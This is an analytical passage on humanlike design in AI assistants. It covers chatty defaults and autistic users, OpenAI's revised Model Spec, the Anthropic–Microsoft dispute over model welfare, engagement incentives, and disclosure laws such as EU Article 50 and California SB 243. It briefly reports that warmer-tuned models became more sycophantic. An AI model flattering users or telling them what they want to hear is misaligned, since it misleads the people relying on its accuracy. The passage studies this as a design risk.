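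Rizvi and colleagues also worry that chatbots may strengthen a prejudice autistic people often face, that they are like robots, if designers treat a flat voice or a preference for typing as less than human. The concern is plausible, but interviews with developers can't show whether a cheerful chatbot changes how anyone treats an autistic colleague.

A settings menu does not fully solve the problem either, because if the default is chatty, the people who find chat hardest have to turn it off.

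### What developers have published

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. In October 2026 the company retired most of the document's detailed style guidance. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI now wants style to adapt to what people prefer.

OpenAI treats opinions differently from style. A user can ask the model to argue for one side, but the model should not choose a side by guessing what the user would like to hear. The distinction is sensible but may be hard to maintain. Ibrahim and colleagues' warmer models, for example, also became more sycophantic. A developer that offers several styles should test the model's accuracy in each.

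*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the revised Model Spec has new guidance on using past chats and memories, and that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully follow the document. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes part of this guidance as using information about a person silently or naturally where possible. This keeps the assistant from constantly reminding users what it remembers, but a user who never learns why the assistant's style changed can't correct a wrong guess.

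Mowshowitz criticizes OpenAI for removing passages on kindness, curiosity and love for humanity, and argues that these were never matters of style. But OpenAI still lists care among the Spec's five values, and defines it partly as attending to people's circumstances. A model can do that in plain prose, for instance by noticing that a user has requested a recipe with an ingredient they are allergic to.

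Anthropic emphasizes character more. In *Claude's new constitution* (2026), the company introduces a document it uses to train its model, Claude. The document describes "the kind of entity we would like Claude to be". In it, Anthropic calls questions about Claude's consciousness and moral status deeply uncertain.

Microsoft's AI division takes a different view. Its 37-page draft code of conduct, which the company intends to use from 2027, focuses on human control (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). In an essay the same week, *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, the division's chief, Mustafa Suleyman (2026), argues that AI has no feelings or consciousness, that developers must not train it to act as though it does, and that Anthropic's approach could make AI harder to control. eWeek's *Microsoft CEO Claude Consciousness Speculation ‘Dangerous’*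 notes that Microsoft and Anthropic are competitors.

Taken literally, Suleyman's rule would stop an assistant from claiming to be thrilled to help, but would still allow it to say "That sounds exhausting." His disagreement with Anthropic matters most when a user asks an assistant whether it has feelings. Suleyman would want the assistant to firmly say no, while Anthropic's position leaves the question open. Neither position gives an assistant a reason to falsely tell a tired writer that it barely slept either.

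### When more conversation suits the company

Ferrario and colleagues warn that companies may choose humanlike designs to increase engagement and keep customers, while users and institutions bear the harm. This conflict is clearest with cues that lengthen a conversation. If Maya asks a friendly question after finishing an edit, the company records another message, but the writer may only want to close the file. One of Skjuve and colleagues' participants complained that they couldn't stop an AI from ending every paragraph with an offer to do something else.

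The interests of a company and its users often coincide. A company that charges a flat subscription pays for the computing behind every extra message, and a business may cancel a writing tool that wastes its employees' time.

A company could check whether a cue serves its users by measuring outcomes they care about. For Maya, these might be how many edits writers keep, how long a report takes to finish, and which version writers choose after a month of using both. If small talk raised the number of messages but improved none of these outcomes, the company would have little reason to keep it except to raise its own engagement figures.

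### Disclosure rules and limits on design

In *We mustn't let AI hack our empathy circuits*, Suleyman calls for national laws and shared norms on how AI models present themselves to users. Some laws already cover part of this, mostly by requiring companies to disclose that an assistant is artificial.

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. California's SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, requires a clear notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. An operator that knows a user is a minor must also remind them at least every three hours during a long conversation that the chatbot is not human. The law exempts chatbots that serve only purposes such as customer service or productivity, so an assistant in a text editor would probably be exempt.

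Companies have to do more to comply with limits on design than with disclosure rules, because adding a label isn't enough. The AI Act also bans systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior in ways that are likely to cause significant harm. In December 2025, China's internet regulator combined disclosure rules and design limits in a draft on humanlike AI services. The draft required providers to tell users that they were talking to an AI and to prompt them to take a break after two hours of continuous use. It also barred providers from designing services with the goal of replacing human contact or encouraging dependence.

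None of these measures forbids a name, a face or a friendly tone in itself. Disclosure can correct a false belief that a person is there, but it helps much less with distraction or the feeling of being watched. For example, the writer who felt chased by Yin and colleagues' cursor already knew it belonged to an AI.
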